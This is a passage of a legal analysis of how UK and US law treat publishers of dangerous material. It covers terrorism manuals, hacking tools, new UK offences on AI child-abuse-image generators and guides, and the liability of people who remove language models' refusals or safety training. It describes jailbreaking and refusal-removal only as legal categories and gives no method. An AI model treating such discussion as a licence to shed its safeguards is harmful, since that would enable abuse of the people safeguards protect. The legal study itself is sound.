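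Writers who want attacks to happen face a heavier charge. Jacob Graham, of Liverpool, wrote a bomb-making manual. *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) reports that he dedicated it to "misfits, social nobodies, anarchists" and terrorists past and future. In 2024 a jury convicted him of possessing and distributing such material and of preparing acts of terrorism, an offence under section 5 of the 2006 Act that covers helping others to carry out attacks. The judge sentenced him to 13 years.

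Hall counted 86 people prosecuted for terrorism-related offences in England and Wales in 2024, only two of whom were acquitted. The main charge was possessing a manual or similar information in eight cases and distributing terrorist publications in 14.

### How courts apply Article 10

J took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing among other things that section 58 violated his freedom of expression. In *Jobe v United Kingdom* (2011, reproduced on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu), the Court quoted the three things the Lords required the Crown to prove: that the defendant had control of a record likely to give a terrorist practical assistance, knew he had it, and knew what kind of information it contained. The Court rejected the complaint as plainly unfounded. It reasoned that section 58 was proportionate because it banned having such material only without a reasonable excuse.

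The excuse therefore limits the offence, as strict scrutiny would in an American case, but it applies to one defendant at a time. A British jury decides whether a particular student or journalist had a good enough reason. An American court would probably strike down section 58. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for keeping even obscene films at home.

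British courts have upheld offences with no such excuse. In *Pwr v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2022), three men had carried the flag of the PKK, a banned Kurdish group, at a demonstration in London. The offence required only that the display would arouse reasonable suspicion that they supported the group, whether or not they knew it would. The Supreme Court accepted that the law restricted their freedom of expression but found the restriction proportionate, partly because the penalty was light, at most six months in prison. The mental element and the excuse matter more for an offence that carries 15 years, because a court could not rely on a light penalty to find it proportionate.

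Publishers have had more success by challenging the evidence. Ahmed Faraz, who worked at an Islamic bookshop in Birmingham, went to prison for selling and publishing books and films that prosecutors said encouraged terrorism. The jury heard that police had found some of the same titles in the homes of known terrorists. In 2012 the Court of Appeal quashed his convictions for distribution because of how the trial had dealt with that evidence. Finding a book in a terrorist's home does not prove that the book encourages terrorism, since terrorists own many of the same books as other people. A publisher of dual-use material would want to make the same point.

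### Supplying a hacking tool

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer without authority or to impair one deliberately. A new section 3A, aimed at people who supply tools for these offences, came into force in 2008. Hall describes its target as the "hacker tools" of organised criminals. The section covers any "article", including a program or data in electronic form, and carries a sentence of up to two years in prison.

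The section has two main limbs. Under the intent limb, it is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer an article intending that somebody use it for one of the Act's main offences, even if the maker has not yet given it to anyone. Under the likelihood limb, it is an offence to supply or offer an article "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way, even if the supplier does not want the crime to happen. The likelihood limb does not cover making a tool and keeping it, so a researcher who writes an attack program to test a theory is at risk under that limb only if they decide to share it.

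The second limb worries people because the Act does not say whether "article" means each copy of a program or the program as a whole. Suppose that 100,000 people download a simple tool for testing passwords and 1,000 use it to break into accounts. Misuse of any one copy is unlikely, but misuse of the program as a whole is certain.

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales, has tried to fill the gap with guidance. It acknowledges that the security industry needs dual-use tools. It tells prosecutors to consider whether the developer made the tool solely to commit offences, whether reputable sellers offer it, and whether many people use it lawfully. They should also consider how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it, for instance by circulating it to vetted security professionals instead of posting it openly. Open posting, which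 helps a publisher under American export rules, may therefore look to British prosecutors like carelessness about misuse.

Known prosecutions have been easier to prove than these examples would be. Goncalo Esteves, from Essex, ran a website where customers paid to check whether antivirus programs would detect their malware. He also sold software to disguise malware and provided technical support. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to two years in prison in 2018. A supplier who helps customers hide malware would struggle to deny knowing how they will use it. The guidance protects researchers whose motives are less obvious only as long as the CPS follows it, and the CPS can change it without Parliament's approval.

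### The promised defence for security researchers

The Computer Misuse Act has no public-interest defence, so a researcher who tests a stranger's system without permission may commit the basic access offence even if the aim is to warn the owner. *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (Computing, 2025) reports that on December 3, 2025, the security minister Dan Jarvis promised a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards. When an MP asked whether the defence would also cover people who gather intelligence on attackers, Jarvis replied in February 2026 that the government was still reviewing the Act (Jarvis, *Cybersecurity*, 2026).

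In May 2026 the King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme of new laws, included a National Security Bill that would update the Computer Misuse Act. In briefing notes quoted in CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, the government promised to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals". Critics thought the proposed protection was too limited. One researcher told The Record about entering a criminal's network during an investigation and raising this with a senior police officer, who said not to worry because prosecutors would take the public interest into account.

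Even a generous defence might do little for people who publish tools. Ministers described a defence for identifying and reporting flaws, which would mainly apply to the access offence. Parliament would have to extend it to section 3A to protect someone who supplies a program to the public. The temporary exemptions in American copyright law also do not cover supplying tools.

### Helping a crime the writer does not want

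Sections 44 to 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 are the most important offences for someone who writes a general guide, because they aren't confined to terrorism or hacking. They apply in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to any act "capable of encouraging or assisting" a crime, whether or not anyone goes on to commit it. They differ in what the defendant must have in mind:

- Section 44 requires an intention to encourage or assist an offence. The Act adds that a person does not have this intention merely because the help was foreseeable.
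- Section 45 requires a belief that an offence will be committed and that the act will encourage or assist it.
- Section 46 requires a belief that one or more of several offences will be committed, without knowing which, and that the act will help with at least one of them.

Section 46 fits a supplier who knows that the customers are criminals but not exactly what they are planning. The defendant in *R v Sadique* (2013) ran a business selling chemicals that had lawful uses but that drug dealers also use to bulk out cocaine and other drugs. The Court of Appeal rejected an argument that the section was too vague to be good law, and later upheld his conviction.

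A guide writer, by contrast, has readers instead of customers and usually knows nothing about them. Suppose a hobbyist posts instructions for defeating a common type of lock. If he thinks only that a burglar might read them, he is not guilty, because section 45 of the Act requires him to believe that a crime will be committed. He is also not guilty if the possibility never occurs to him, however careless that is, because the test is what he actually believed. But if the page has half a million readers and he is sure that at least one of them will use it for a burglary, he seems to have the required belief. It is enough to believe that the crime will happen if some condition is met, such as the owner being away.

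On that reading, British law can punish someone for publishing material that is useful to many people while knowing that an unidentified few will misuse it. American courts probably protect such publication. A British court might avoid convicting the writer by requiring a belief that a reasonably specific crime would be committed. But the section does not clearly require the writer to know who will commit it, and prosecutors have used the 2007 Act so little that the point remains open.

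The writer's main protection is section 50, which gives a defence to a person who acted reasonably in the circumstances they knew of or reasonably believed existed. The court must consider how serious the expected crime was, and any purpose or authority the defendant claims. The locksport hobbyist could argue that owners will now buy better locks. But the defendant must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that publishing was reasonable. This is less favourable to the defendant than section 58, under which the prosecution must disprove the excuse.

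### The Independent Reviewer's work on generative AI

In July 2025 Hall devoted much of his annual report to generative AI and asked whether existing offences would cover people who build, adapt or share models for terrorists. He concluded that they mostly would if the purpose was to help with attacks. Someone who creates a model to supply attack plans to terrorists would be preparing terrorism under section 5. Chatbot advice on driving a vehicle into people on a bridge would count as information under section 58, just as advice from a manual would.

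Hall sees no reason why a model specially adapted to provide attack-planning information should not itself count as information intrinsically useful to terrorists, even though a user must still ask it questions. Anyone who knowingly had a copy would then need a reasonable excuse. He thinks possession would be harder to prove against a person who only queries a model on somebody else's server, and he doubts that the ban on viewing material online would cover every such conversation.

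No court has ruled on this. The argument is sound for a model trained on bomb manuals for terrorist use, but much weaker for a general model that has only lost its refusals. Such a model can also translate letters and write computer code, so a defendant could argue that it is useful to anyone, like the street atlas. The American dispute over whether weights are speech matters less here, because section 58 applies to any electronic record containing the kind of information it covers.

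Hall made a similar distinction when he considered who else might deserve prosecution. He thought supplying the enormous datasets used to train general models was too remote from any attack, but a dataset tailored to make a model produce terrorist content might be a proper target. He regarded jailbreaking as too remote unless the person did it specifically to obtain such content. He gave weight to free expression, recalling that the man who murdered a worshipper near a London mosque in 2017 had been obsessed with a BBC documentary. Nobody thought the BBC should have censored itself because one viewer might turn to violence.

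The 2007 Act can extend liability further through section 58. Parliament excluded several terrorism offences from sections 45 and 46, including distribution under section 2, because they already punish conduct well before an attack, but it did not exclude section 58. Someone who creates a model designed to write bomb-making manuals, believing that a user will get one from it, could be guilty of assisting the user's possession offence. Hall saw a clear risk of overcriminalisation, since the creator is two steps removed from any violence. He called the 2007 Act "seriously unwieldy" and wanted Parliament to simplify it.

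He found gaps in how the law covers propaganda. Section 2 covers a service that gives people access to an existing publication, but in his view it does not cover one that lets them generate new publications. A chatbot built to radicalise lonely people in private conversation may involve no offence at all, because nobody publishes anything to another person and a chatbot cannot itself commit a crime.

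Hall looked to section 3A as a model for closing these gaps because it punishes the maker of a tool without proof of any link to the eventual user. He first considered an offence of making or supplying a program intending it to generate terrorist content, but rejected it as too broad. It could catch a satirist, and it could also catch the developer of any popular chatbot, because English law allows a jury to find that people intend what they know is virtually certain to happen. He instead suggested an offence of making or supplying a program specifically designed to stir up hatred on the grounds of race, religion or sexuality. He thought this would be easier to prove and would cover most terrorist propaganda without labelling the maker a terrorist.

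The words "specifically designed" would exclude general-purpose developers, but also most people who remove safeguards. Someone who removes all of a model's refusals has designed it to answer any request, not specifically to produce racist propaganda. Hall also admitted that he knew of no chatbot built for terrorist radicalisation. The proposal would not change the law on explosives or cyberattacks, which he considered adequate.

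The Home Secretary replied that December in *Response to the 2023 annual report* (Mahmood, 2025). She accepted that terrorism law was difficult to apply to "upstream" people such as developers and data engineers, and agreed to include Hall's recommendation in the government's wider plans for AI legislation. This committed her only to considering the offence. The King's Speech five months later contained no AI bill, as SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) observed. It did promise to criminalise creating and sharing harmful violent material online, according to DLA Piper (2026), but this proposal does not concern the programs that produce such material. Hall's term ended in November 2026, and Rupert Jones succeeded him.

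It is a crime in the UK to possess information that is by its nature designed to help terrorists. Prosecutors don't have to prove a terrorist purpose, but an objectively reasonable excuse is a defence. Recklessness about encouraging or assisting terrorism is enough to convict someone who distributes a terrorist publication, and believing that criminal use is likely is enough to convict someone who supplies a hacking tool. Someone who writes any other guide is liable if they intend it to assist a crime, or if they believe that a crime will be committed and that the guide will assist it, unless they can prove that publishing it was reasonable.

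## The UK's 2026 offences on abuse-image generators and guides

Hall wanted an offence for people who make programs designed to stir up hatred. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on April 29, creates a comparable offence for programs designed to generate images of child sexual abuse. The new offence is the clearest British law yet aimed at people who modify AI models. The Act also extends an older offence of possessing child-abuse manuals to cover guides to making abuse images with AI. Neither change was in force in late August, although a related ban on "nudification" tools was.

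### The models and guides that prompted the law

British law already made it a crime to make, possess or share child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including realistic AI-generated images, but owning a model fine-tuned to produce such images was not a crime. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) describes offenders who fine-tune ordinary image models on abuse images or pictures of a particular child, and sometimes sell the results at a large profit.

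AI-generated abuse images harm real children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to remove them, found an anonymous web page with links to altered models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. Offenders have also used AI images to groom and blackmail children.

In March 2023 the IWF also found a written guide to generating CSAM with a mainstream image model, which had been widely shared on dark-web forums. In May it found another, on building models from a person's own collection of abuse images. Shorter guides, some only a page long, also circulated. The government cites these discoveries as its reason for changing the law on manuals.

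The IWF assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos over 2024 and 2025, and identified 3,443 videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Parliament was dealing with a harm that was already happening. But image models improved greatly over the same period, so nobody can tell from these figures how many offenders learned from a guide.

### What section 72 forbids

Section 72 adds an offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 for England and Wales, and sections 73 and 74 add similar offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland. It is an offence to make or adapt a "thing" "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation ...", or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The Act's term for such a thing is a "CSA image-generator".

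A "thing" includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service", so the offence can cover a file of model weights, a script, or a website that makes images on request. The images covered are photographs, computer-made images that look like photographs and, except in Scotland, certain drawings and cartoons. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In England and Wales, anyone sentenced to at least 12 months must register with the police as a sex offender.

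Someone who keeps an abuse-image generator on a laptop is guilty unless they can prove a defence. Prosecutors need not prove that anyone has used the generator, or that the defendant meant to use it. This goes further than the hacking-tool offence, which depends on what the supplier intends or believes.

The main limit is in the words "for use for". A company that releases a general image model has made it for illustration, advertising and many other purposes, and the model doesn't become a CSA image-generator when an offender uses it to make an abuse image. A person who fine-tunes the same model on abuse images has plainly adapted it for making more of them.

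The offence is harder to apply to someone who removes all of an image model's safeguards. The altered model may well produce CSAM, but the person may have wanted it for lawful pornography, or may object to safeguards on principle. The Act is unclear about whether a court should consider what the person wanted the model for or what the model is suited to. The first reading is more natural, partly because Parliament included an explicit "reasonable person" test in the nudification offence but not in this one. If that reading is right, the prosecution would have to prove that CSAM was among the uses the person had in mind. A jury could infer this from the forum where the person advertised the model or from the sample images posted with it.

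The Home Office says in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models specifically to make CSAM. But neither "optimise" nor "specifically" appears in the offence. The factsheet isn't law, and the Home Office published this version 12 days after the Act became law. Under *Pepper v Hart* (1993), courts may consult what ministers told Parliament when a statute is ambiguous, but a department's later summary carries much less weight. The assurance is probably correct for developers of general models, because the phrase "for use for" already protects them. A hobbyist who specialises in image models with no limits on sexual content can rely on it less.

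### The defences and the rules for hosts

The defendant has to prove any defence. There are four main ones:

- **Unrequested material.** A person who possesses a generator has a defence if someone sent it without being asked and the person did not keep it for an unreasonable time.
- **Ignorance.** A person who possesses, supplies or offers a generator has a defence if they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect.
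- **Crime prevention.** A person may act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world.
- **Official work.** The intelligence agencies have a defence when carrying out their functions. So does the communications regulator Ofcom, along with people who help it, when doing online-safety work.

The first two don't help someone accused of making or adapting a generator, who could hardly be unaware of what they were building.

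People outside the police can also use the crime-prevention defence. A computer scientist who obtains a generator to build software that recognises its images could argue that they did so to detect crime. The Protection of Children Act 1978 has a similar defence for people who make an abuse image, but they must prove that making it was necessary. The scientist might therefore be allowed to keep the generator but commit a crime by running it. Section 72 has no separate defence for academic research or for a legitimate reason, so someone who studies these models only to learn how fine-tuning works would be at risk.

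The Act separately protects websites that host other people's files. It defines an internet service provider broadly enough to include a site like Hugging Face. Such a site is not liable for storing a user's file if it did not know the file was a generator when the user uploaded it, and promptly removes or blocks the file on finding out. Companies that only carry data across a network, or copy it temporarily to speed up delivery, are also protected if they meet certain conditions.

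These rules do not require a host to search for generators. But when somebody complains about a file, the host can find out what the model does only by running it, which might produce an illegal image. The safe course is to delete the file on suspicion, so hosts will probably remove some lawful models.

UK nationals and British companies can commit the offence overseas. If a company commits it, directors and managers who consented to the offence or connived at it are personally liable.

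### Whether a guide or dataset could be a "thing"

An online guide to making CSAM is information in electronic form, and it helps people create CSAM. Section 72, read literally, therefore covers the guide as well as the model, and the guide's author could face five years in prison.

The rest of the Act suggests a narrower reading. Parliament dealt with guides separately in section 75, with a lower maximum sentence and a defence for people who have a legitimate reason. If every digital guide were also a generator, prosecutors could get around that defence by charging the more serious offence. The Scottish provisions also support this reading. They define the manuals offence to include advice on how to commit the Scottish generator offence, which would be odd to spell out if the advice were already a generator. The name "image-generator" also suits something that generates images, and courts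 sometimes consider the label Parliament gives to a defined term.

However, English criminal offences often overlap, and the word "facilitating" must cover something beyond the program that makes the picture. It could cover an add-on that alters another model, or a script that prepares the training. A court would probably include those but exclude written guides. The text does not require that exclusion, though, and a prosecutor might argue that the offence covers distributing a particularly damaging guide.

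A dataset is more likely to count, because a training program uses it directly and the user need not understand it. Possessing a dataset of abuse images is already a crime, so section 72 would matter for a collection that contains no illegal image, such as ordinary photographs of one child, sorted and captioned for training a model to produce abuse images of that child. A general collection of photographs for training image models falls outside the offence because it was not made for that purpose. So do examples compiled to teach a model to *refuse* requests for CSAM, even though a person could misuse them.

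### Possessing advice on making abuse images

Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 made it a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess any item containing advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. Its definition of abuse included making indecent photographs of children but excluded making "pseudo-photographs", which are images that only appear to be photographs. Most realistic AI images are pseudo-photographs, so the guides that the IWF found in 2023 probably fell outside the offence, even if the images they helped people make were illegal.

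Section 75 of the 2026 Act closes the gap by adding advice about "creating CSA images". These images include pseudo-photographs and the drawings and cartoons that English law prohibits. The maximum sentence for possessing an AI manual is three years, as the online-safety charity SWGfL notes. Section 76 creates an equivalent offence in Scotland with the same maximum.

The defences are more generous than those for generators. A defendant can prove that they had a legitimate reason for having the item, that they had not looked at it and had no reason to suspect what it contained, or that somebody sent it to them without being asked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The Act does not define a legitimate reason, but an IWF analyst or a journalist investigating the forums would presumably have one. The burden on the defendant is heavier than under section 58 of the Terrorism Act.

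The offence on guides does not cover most technical writing about image models. A paper on fine-tuning does not count as advice about creating CSAM merely because an offender could use its method for that purpose. A paper reporting that a certain model produces CSAM when somebody removes its filter comes closer to the offence, but describing a weakness is different from advising people to exploit it. A safety researcher who keeps one of the 2023 guides to study it does possess a manual, and would have to rely on the legitimate-reason defence.

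The offence covers possession, not writing or publishing. Authors will usually be covered because they have a copy, but a prosecutor who thought the three-year maximum sentence too short could use the general offences of assisting crime in the Serious Crime Act 2007. Section 77 of the 2026 Act also makes it an offence to run an online service, or facilitate the sharing of content on one, with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. That offence carries up to 10 years in prison, but it is harder to prove because the prosecution must show intention.

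### Permission to test models

To test whether its model will produce CSAM, a developer has to prompt it to do so. If the model generates the material, the developer may have committed an offence. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) describes this risk as an obstacle to proper testing. Without a defence, companies have a reason to avoid testing their own products thoroughly.

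Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations giving a defence to people the government authorises to investigate whether a technology was made or adapted to produce prohibited material, and to test whether it can do so. The government may attach conditions, charge fees and create fines for breaches. The defence can cover the offences on generators, manuals and abuse images, and several others, including those on extreme pornography.

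The Act does not limit who may apply for permission. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the government said it would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF. The Home Office's factsheet likewise refers to "relevant organisations", so a student or independent researcher may struggle to get permission.

The power to make the testing regulations has been in force since June 29, 2026, but a tester has a defence under the scheme only after ministers have made them and authorised that tester. People outside the scheme must rely on the ordinary defences, which are narrow for anyone who generates an image.

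### The ban on nudification tools

Section 99 now makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer a thing for use as a generator of fake nude or sexual images of adults. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Possessing a generator is not an offence under this section. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Act, says the offence targets people who provide and distribute software for stripping the clothes from pictures of real people.

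The purpose test is objective. A person makes or supplies a tool for this use if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that they did. A developer who markets an app with before-and-after pictures cannot avoid liability by claiming the app was meant for fashion design. An objective test makes purpose easier to prove, but someone who honestly had a different purpose could also be convicted.

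The developer has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to make images without the subject's consent. This defence suits a company that runs its own service, but it is harder to apply to someone who releases open weights, who could argue that training the model to refuse was all they could reasonably do. Someone who removes that training and uploads the result could hardly make the same argument if a reasonable person would think the upload was meant for making such images.

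In October 2026, the Home Office issued *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, guidance for police on the offence. It is non-statutory, so courts must still interpret the offence themselves.

### Which provisions are in force

The generator and manual offences did not take effect on June 29, 2026, although Kingsley Napley wrote in May that the Act would start then. Under section 255 of the Act, most provisions start only on a day that the Secretary of State appoints by regulations. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) correctly reported in July that only certain provisions had started on June 29, including the nudification offence and the power to create a testing defence. In late August, the official text still marked sections 72 to 76, which contain the generator and manual offences, as prospective.

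The government has since brought more of the Act into force, including its offences on violent and other extreme pornography, which began on November 6. A Ministry of Justice circular on newly started offences, reported by Powell in *MOJ circular*, does not list sections 72 to 76. This is weak evidence that those sections are not in force, because the Home Office is responsible for them and the Ministry's circular might not mention them. Any later commencement regulations would show whether they now apply.

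Once the offences start, they will also affect people who acquired a generator or manual earlier. When the pornography offences were about to begin, the Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) warned people to delete the relevant images beforehand, because possession is a continuing act. The same reasoning would apply to a model downloaded years ago and forgotten on a hard drive, although its owner might prove one of the defences.

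### AI-generated abuse images in American law

American legislatures face a difficulty that Parliament did not, because the First Amendment protects some of the images themselves. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban sexual images of children even when they are not obscene, mainly because making them requires abusing a child. Congress later extended the federal ban to images that only appear to show a child, including computer-generated ones.

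The Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Nobody abuses a child to produce a wholly virtual image, so the reasoning in *Ferber* did not apply. The government argued that such images encourage paedophiles, but the Court thought the link to any actual crime too indirect. The government also argued that convincing fakes would make it harder to prosecute people over real photographs. The Court replied that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. The second argument is stronger now that AI images can pass for photographs, but the ruling still stands.

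*Ashcroft* still allows many prosecutions. The Court did not decide whether people have a right to make an innocent picture of a real child sexual, and several federal appeals courts have since upheld bans on doing so. A model that reproduces a known victim's face raises the same concern. Obscene images are also unprotected, even if the child is imaginary, and Congress passed a law against them in 2003. To be obscene, an image must appeal to a prurient interest in sex, be patently offensive, and lack serious artistic, scientific or other value. Much AI-generated CSAM would meet that definition.

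The 2003 law also made it a crime to offer or request CSAM. Michael Williams, convicted after offering images in an internet chat room, argued that this part of the law was too broad. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two, holding that offers to supply illegal material are unprotected even if the speaker has none. Justice Antonin Scalia added that people could still offer simulated images openly as simulated. *Williams* would help convict someone who promises to make abuse images of a real child to order. It is less useful against someone who offers only a model, since a model contains no pictures and can produce many other things.

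It is more doubtful that US law can punish private possession of such images. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using the open image model Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children, and with sending some to a 15-year-old boy. In February 2025 Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge under *Stanley v. Georgia*, which protects keeping obscene material at home. The Supreme Court had made an exception for CSAM in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), but it did so to protect the real children in the pictures. Peterson did not dismiss the charges of producing and distributing the images or of sending obscene material to a minor. The government appealed to the Seventh Circuit, which covers Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana.

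### American laws on the tools

Tennessee's law is the closest American equivalent to section 72. Since July 2025 it has made it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software or technology designed to create AI-generated CSAM or facilitate its creation. Texas's law is narrower. A general AI statute, in effect since January 2026, forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the *sole* intent of producing CSAM or helping to produce it, and the state's attorney general enforces it through civil penalties. A person who removes a model's safeguards so that it will comply with any request does not have that sole intent.

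A court might consider a First Amendment defense in Tennessee, because the state is in the Sixth Circuit, where *Junger* held that the amendment covers source code. The state could reply, as in *Corley*, that it is regulating what the software does. But that argument fits less well here than it did for a DVD-unlocking program, because the law singles out software by the content of the images it makes.

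The state's better argument is that it can lawfully ban most of these pictures. A tool designed to produce obscene images, or sexual images of identifiable children, has little connection with protected speech. The law is vulnerable if it also covers tools for making non-obscene images of imaginary children, which *Ashcroft* protects. A ban on possession is also riskier than a ban on supply. If Peterson is right that people may keep obscene images of imaginary children at home, they could argue for a right to keep the program too. The state would answer that the program's purpose is to produce new images, and Peterson did not extend *Stanley* to production.

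In the United States, a written guide would be better protected than software. Punishing someone just for owning a guide, as section 75 will do, would probably be unconstitutional under *Stanley*, but a person who gave the guide to others to help them make illegal images could be liable under the reasoning in *Rice*.

Once section 72 is in force, a UK court must ask whether somebody made or adapted a thing to create CSAM or help create it. Owning a guide to making such images will be an offence under section 75 unless the owner proves a legitimate reason or another defence. In the United States, a ban on tools for creating CSAM is most likely to survive if it covers only tools designed to produce obscene images or sexual images of identifiable children.

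## How the two legal systems would treat six publications

Five features explain most of the outcomes in cases on other dangerous publications: whether the material is prose or a working tool, whether it helps with a specific crime or provides a general capability, what the publisher wanted or knew, whether the law punishes possession or only publication, and whether the government acts before or after publication.

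### Where the cases agree and conflict

A publisher who gives concrete help with a crime and wants it to happen can be liable under *Rice* in the United States and commits an offence under section 44 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 in Britain. Both systems can also punish someone who helps a particular person while knowing what that person plans. They differ when a publisher expects a few unknown readers to misuse a guide and publishes it anyway. Under the reasoning in *Smith & Wesson*, that expectation does not make the publisher an accomplice, but it may be enough for an offence under section 45 of the 2007 Act. For terrorist publications, British law requires only recklessness.

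American law treats prose explanations and working code very differently. A ban on prose that explains a technique normally faces strict scrutiny, while *Corley* applied intermediate scrutiny to a ban on a program that carries out the technique. In the Third Circuit, purely functional code has no First Amendment protection at all. Accordingly, the American laws that punish suppliers who had no criminal purpose, such as the DVD-tool ban and New Jersey's gun-file law, apply to tools. British statutes mostly ignore the distinction. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act covers a record of information, the hacking-tool offence covers an "article", which can be electronic data, and section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers a "thing", which can be electronic information. A PDF of typed instructions could fit all three descriptions, though a court might well read the last two more narrowly.

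Both systems treat material about a general capability more leniently than material about a specific crime. Volokh cites two American examples. In *Chicago Lock Co. v. Fanberg* (1982), the Ninth Circuit refused to stop the publication of manuals that helped people make keys for certain locks from their serial numbers. In *National Federation of the Blind v. Loompanics Enterprises* (1996), a Maryland judge held that the publisher of a how-to book on trademark infringement could be liable for its readers' infringements. Locksmiths routinely make keys for lawful purposes, whereas the trademark book taught readers how to infringe. *Fanberg* was a trade secrets case, so it is only a rough guide to the First Amendment. English courts draw a similar line when they exclude a street atlas from section 58. New Jersey's law is an exception because it applies to a file regardless of the file's lawful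 uses.

The two systems differ most over possession. A person in England can go to prison for keeping a terrorist manual without a reasonable excuse, and section 75 of the 2026 Act will apply a similar rule to guides on making abuse images. In the United States, *Stanley* would probably bar prosecution for possessing either.

The two countries differ less on when the law intervenes. Both prefer to punish people after they publish, and both largely exempt published information from their export controls. But a British judge could probably block a publication on weaker evidence than Justice Stewart's standard requires.

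### Six examples

The examples assume that the publisher posts the material openly and does not want anyone to commit a crime, but realises that somebody might. The exceptions are the abuse-image guide, whose publisher shares it on a forum for people who want such images, and the private adviser, who is talking to one person who has described a planned crime. In the table, "settled" means that the answer comes from a binding decision or the plain words of a statute, and all other answers are inferences.

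| Publication | US: likely charge and strongest defence | US: probable result | UK: likely charge and strongest defence | UK: probable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paper reporting that safety training can be undone | Aiding a reader's crime. Defence: no criminal purpose, and the First Amendment protects scientific prose | Lawful. Close to settled | Assisting crime under the 2007 Act. Defence: no belief that the paper would help anyone commit a crime | Lawful. Strong inference |
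| 2. General public guide to removing refusals | Aiding a reader's crime. Defence: no criminal purpose, and the First Amendment protects prose | Lawful. Inference from the purpose cases | Assisting crime under section 45 or 46. Defence: publishing was reasonable | Probably no conviction, with real doubt. Inference |
| 3. Automated tool for removing refusals | Aiding a user's crime. Defence: no criminal purpose and many lawful uses | Lawful now, though a new ban might survive. Inference | Supplying a hacking tool, or section 46. Defence: no belief that criminal use was likely | Uncertain; depends on the model and the marketing. Inference |
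| 4. Guide to retraining an image model for CSAM | Aiding the production of illegal images. Defence: the guide also serves to make images that the First Amendment protects | Guilty if it helped someone make illegal images. Inference from *Rice* | Possessing a manual under section 75. Defence: a legitimate reason | Guilty once section 75 is in force. Settled by its wording |
| 5. Weights and a dataset tuned for weapons assistance | The bomb-making statute. Defence: no intent that anyone commit a violent crime | Not guilty without that intent. Settled for this statute; other laws may apply | Sections 58 and 2 of the Terrorism Acts. Defence to section 58: a reasonable excuse, such as research | Guilty over the dataset if there is no excuse: close to settled. Probably guilty over the weights: inference |
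| 6. Private advice to someone known to plan a crime | Aiding the crime, or the knowledge limb of the bomb-making statute. Defence: the adviser did not want the crime | Guilty. Settled for bombs; partly inference for other crimes | Assisting crime under section 45. Defence: acting reasonably | Guilty, even if the crime never happens. Settled |

The research paper is the safest of the six. In 2003 the Justice Department asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the conviction of a man named McDanel for telling people about a security flaw. According to Volokh, the department argued that this was a crime only if the speaker meant to help people break in, rather than to press the software's producer to fix the flaw. The department conceded that prosecutors had not proved such an intent. A researcher who reports that safety training is easy to undo has a similar lawful purpose. In Britain, a prosecutor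 would have to show that the researcher believed the paper would help somebody commit a crime, and a paper that reports a weakness without the working details gives little help.

The abuse-image guide is at the other extreme, because it explains how to commit the offence. An American jury could infer the author's purpose from the text and the forum, much as Luttig thought a jury could with *Hit Man*. The author might argue that the guide was meant for images of imaginary children, but *Ashcroft* protects those only if they are not obscene. British prosecutors would have an easier task under section 75, since they need only prove that the author had the guide. Until that section takes effect, they could charge the author with assisting the making of indecent pseudo-photographs.

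Private advice is a straightforward case when the adviser wants the crime committed. Volokh considers a retired burglar whose friend asks how to disable an alarm. The retired burglar explains how, but urges the friend to give up the job and refuses any share of the proceeds. Volokh would still let the law punish him.

American law has not gone quite that far. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a person who actively takes part in a crime, knowing its full extent in advance, intends it. The Court left open the case of a shopkeeper who knowingly sells a gun to a criminal and does not care what happens next. The retired burglar falls between the two. Knowledge is enough under one part of the bomb-making statute, and some states' facilitation laws make it enough for other felonies. For minor crimes, courts may require intent, as a California court did in *People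 v. Lauria* (1967).

An adviser might also cite the Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided in March 2026. Kaley Chiles, a Colorado counsellor, challenged a state law against therapy intended to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The lower courts had treated the law as regulation of professional conduct. According to *The First Amendment in Therapy*, the Supreme Court held that the law restricted speech by viewpoint when applied to counselling that consisted only of talk. A government therefore cannot avoid the First Amendment just by calling one-to-one advice conduct. The ruling is unlikely to protect someone who advises a bomber, because the law on aiding crime applies regardless of the adviser's opinions, and speech integral to a crime remains unprotected.

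### The general guide

Suppose a programmer writes a clear guide to removing a language model's refusals. It contains nothing about bombs or fraud. Its readers include novelists, security testers, people who dislike being refused, and a few criminals.

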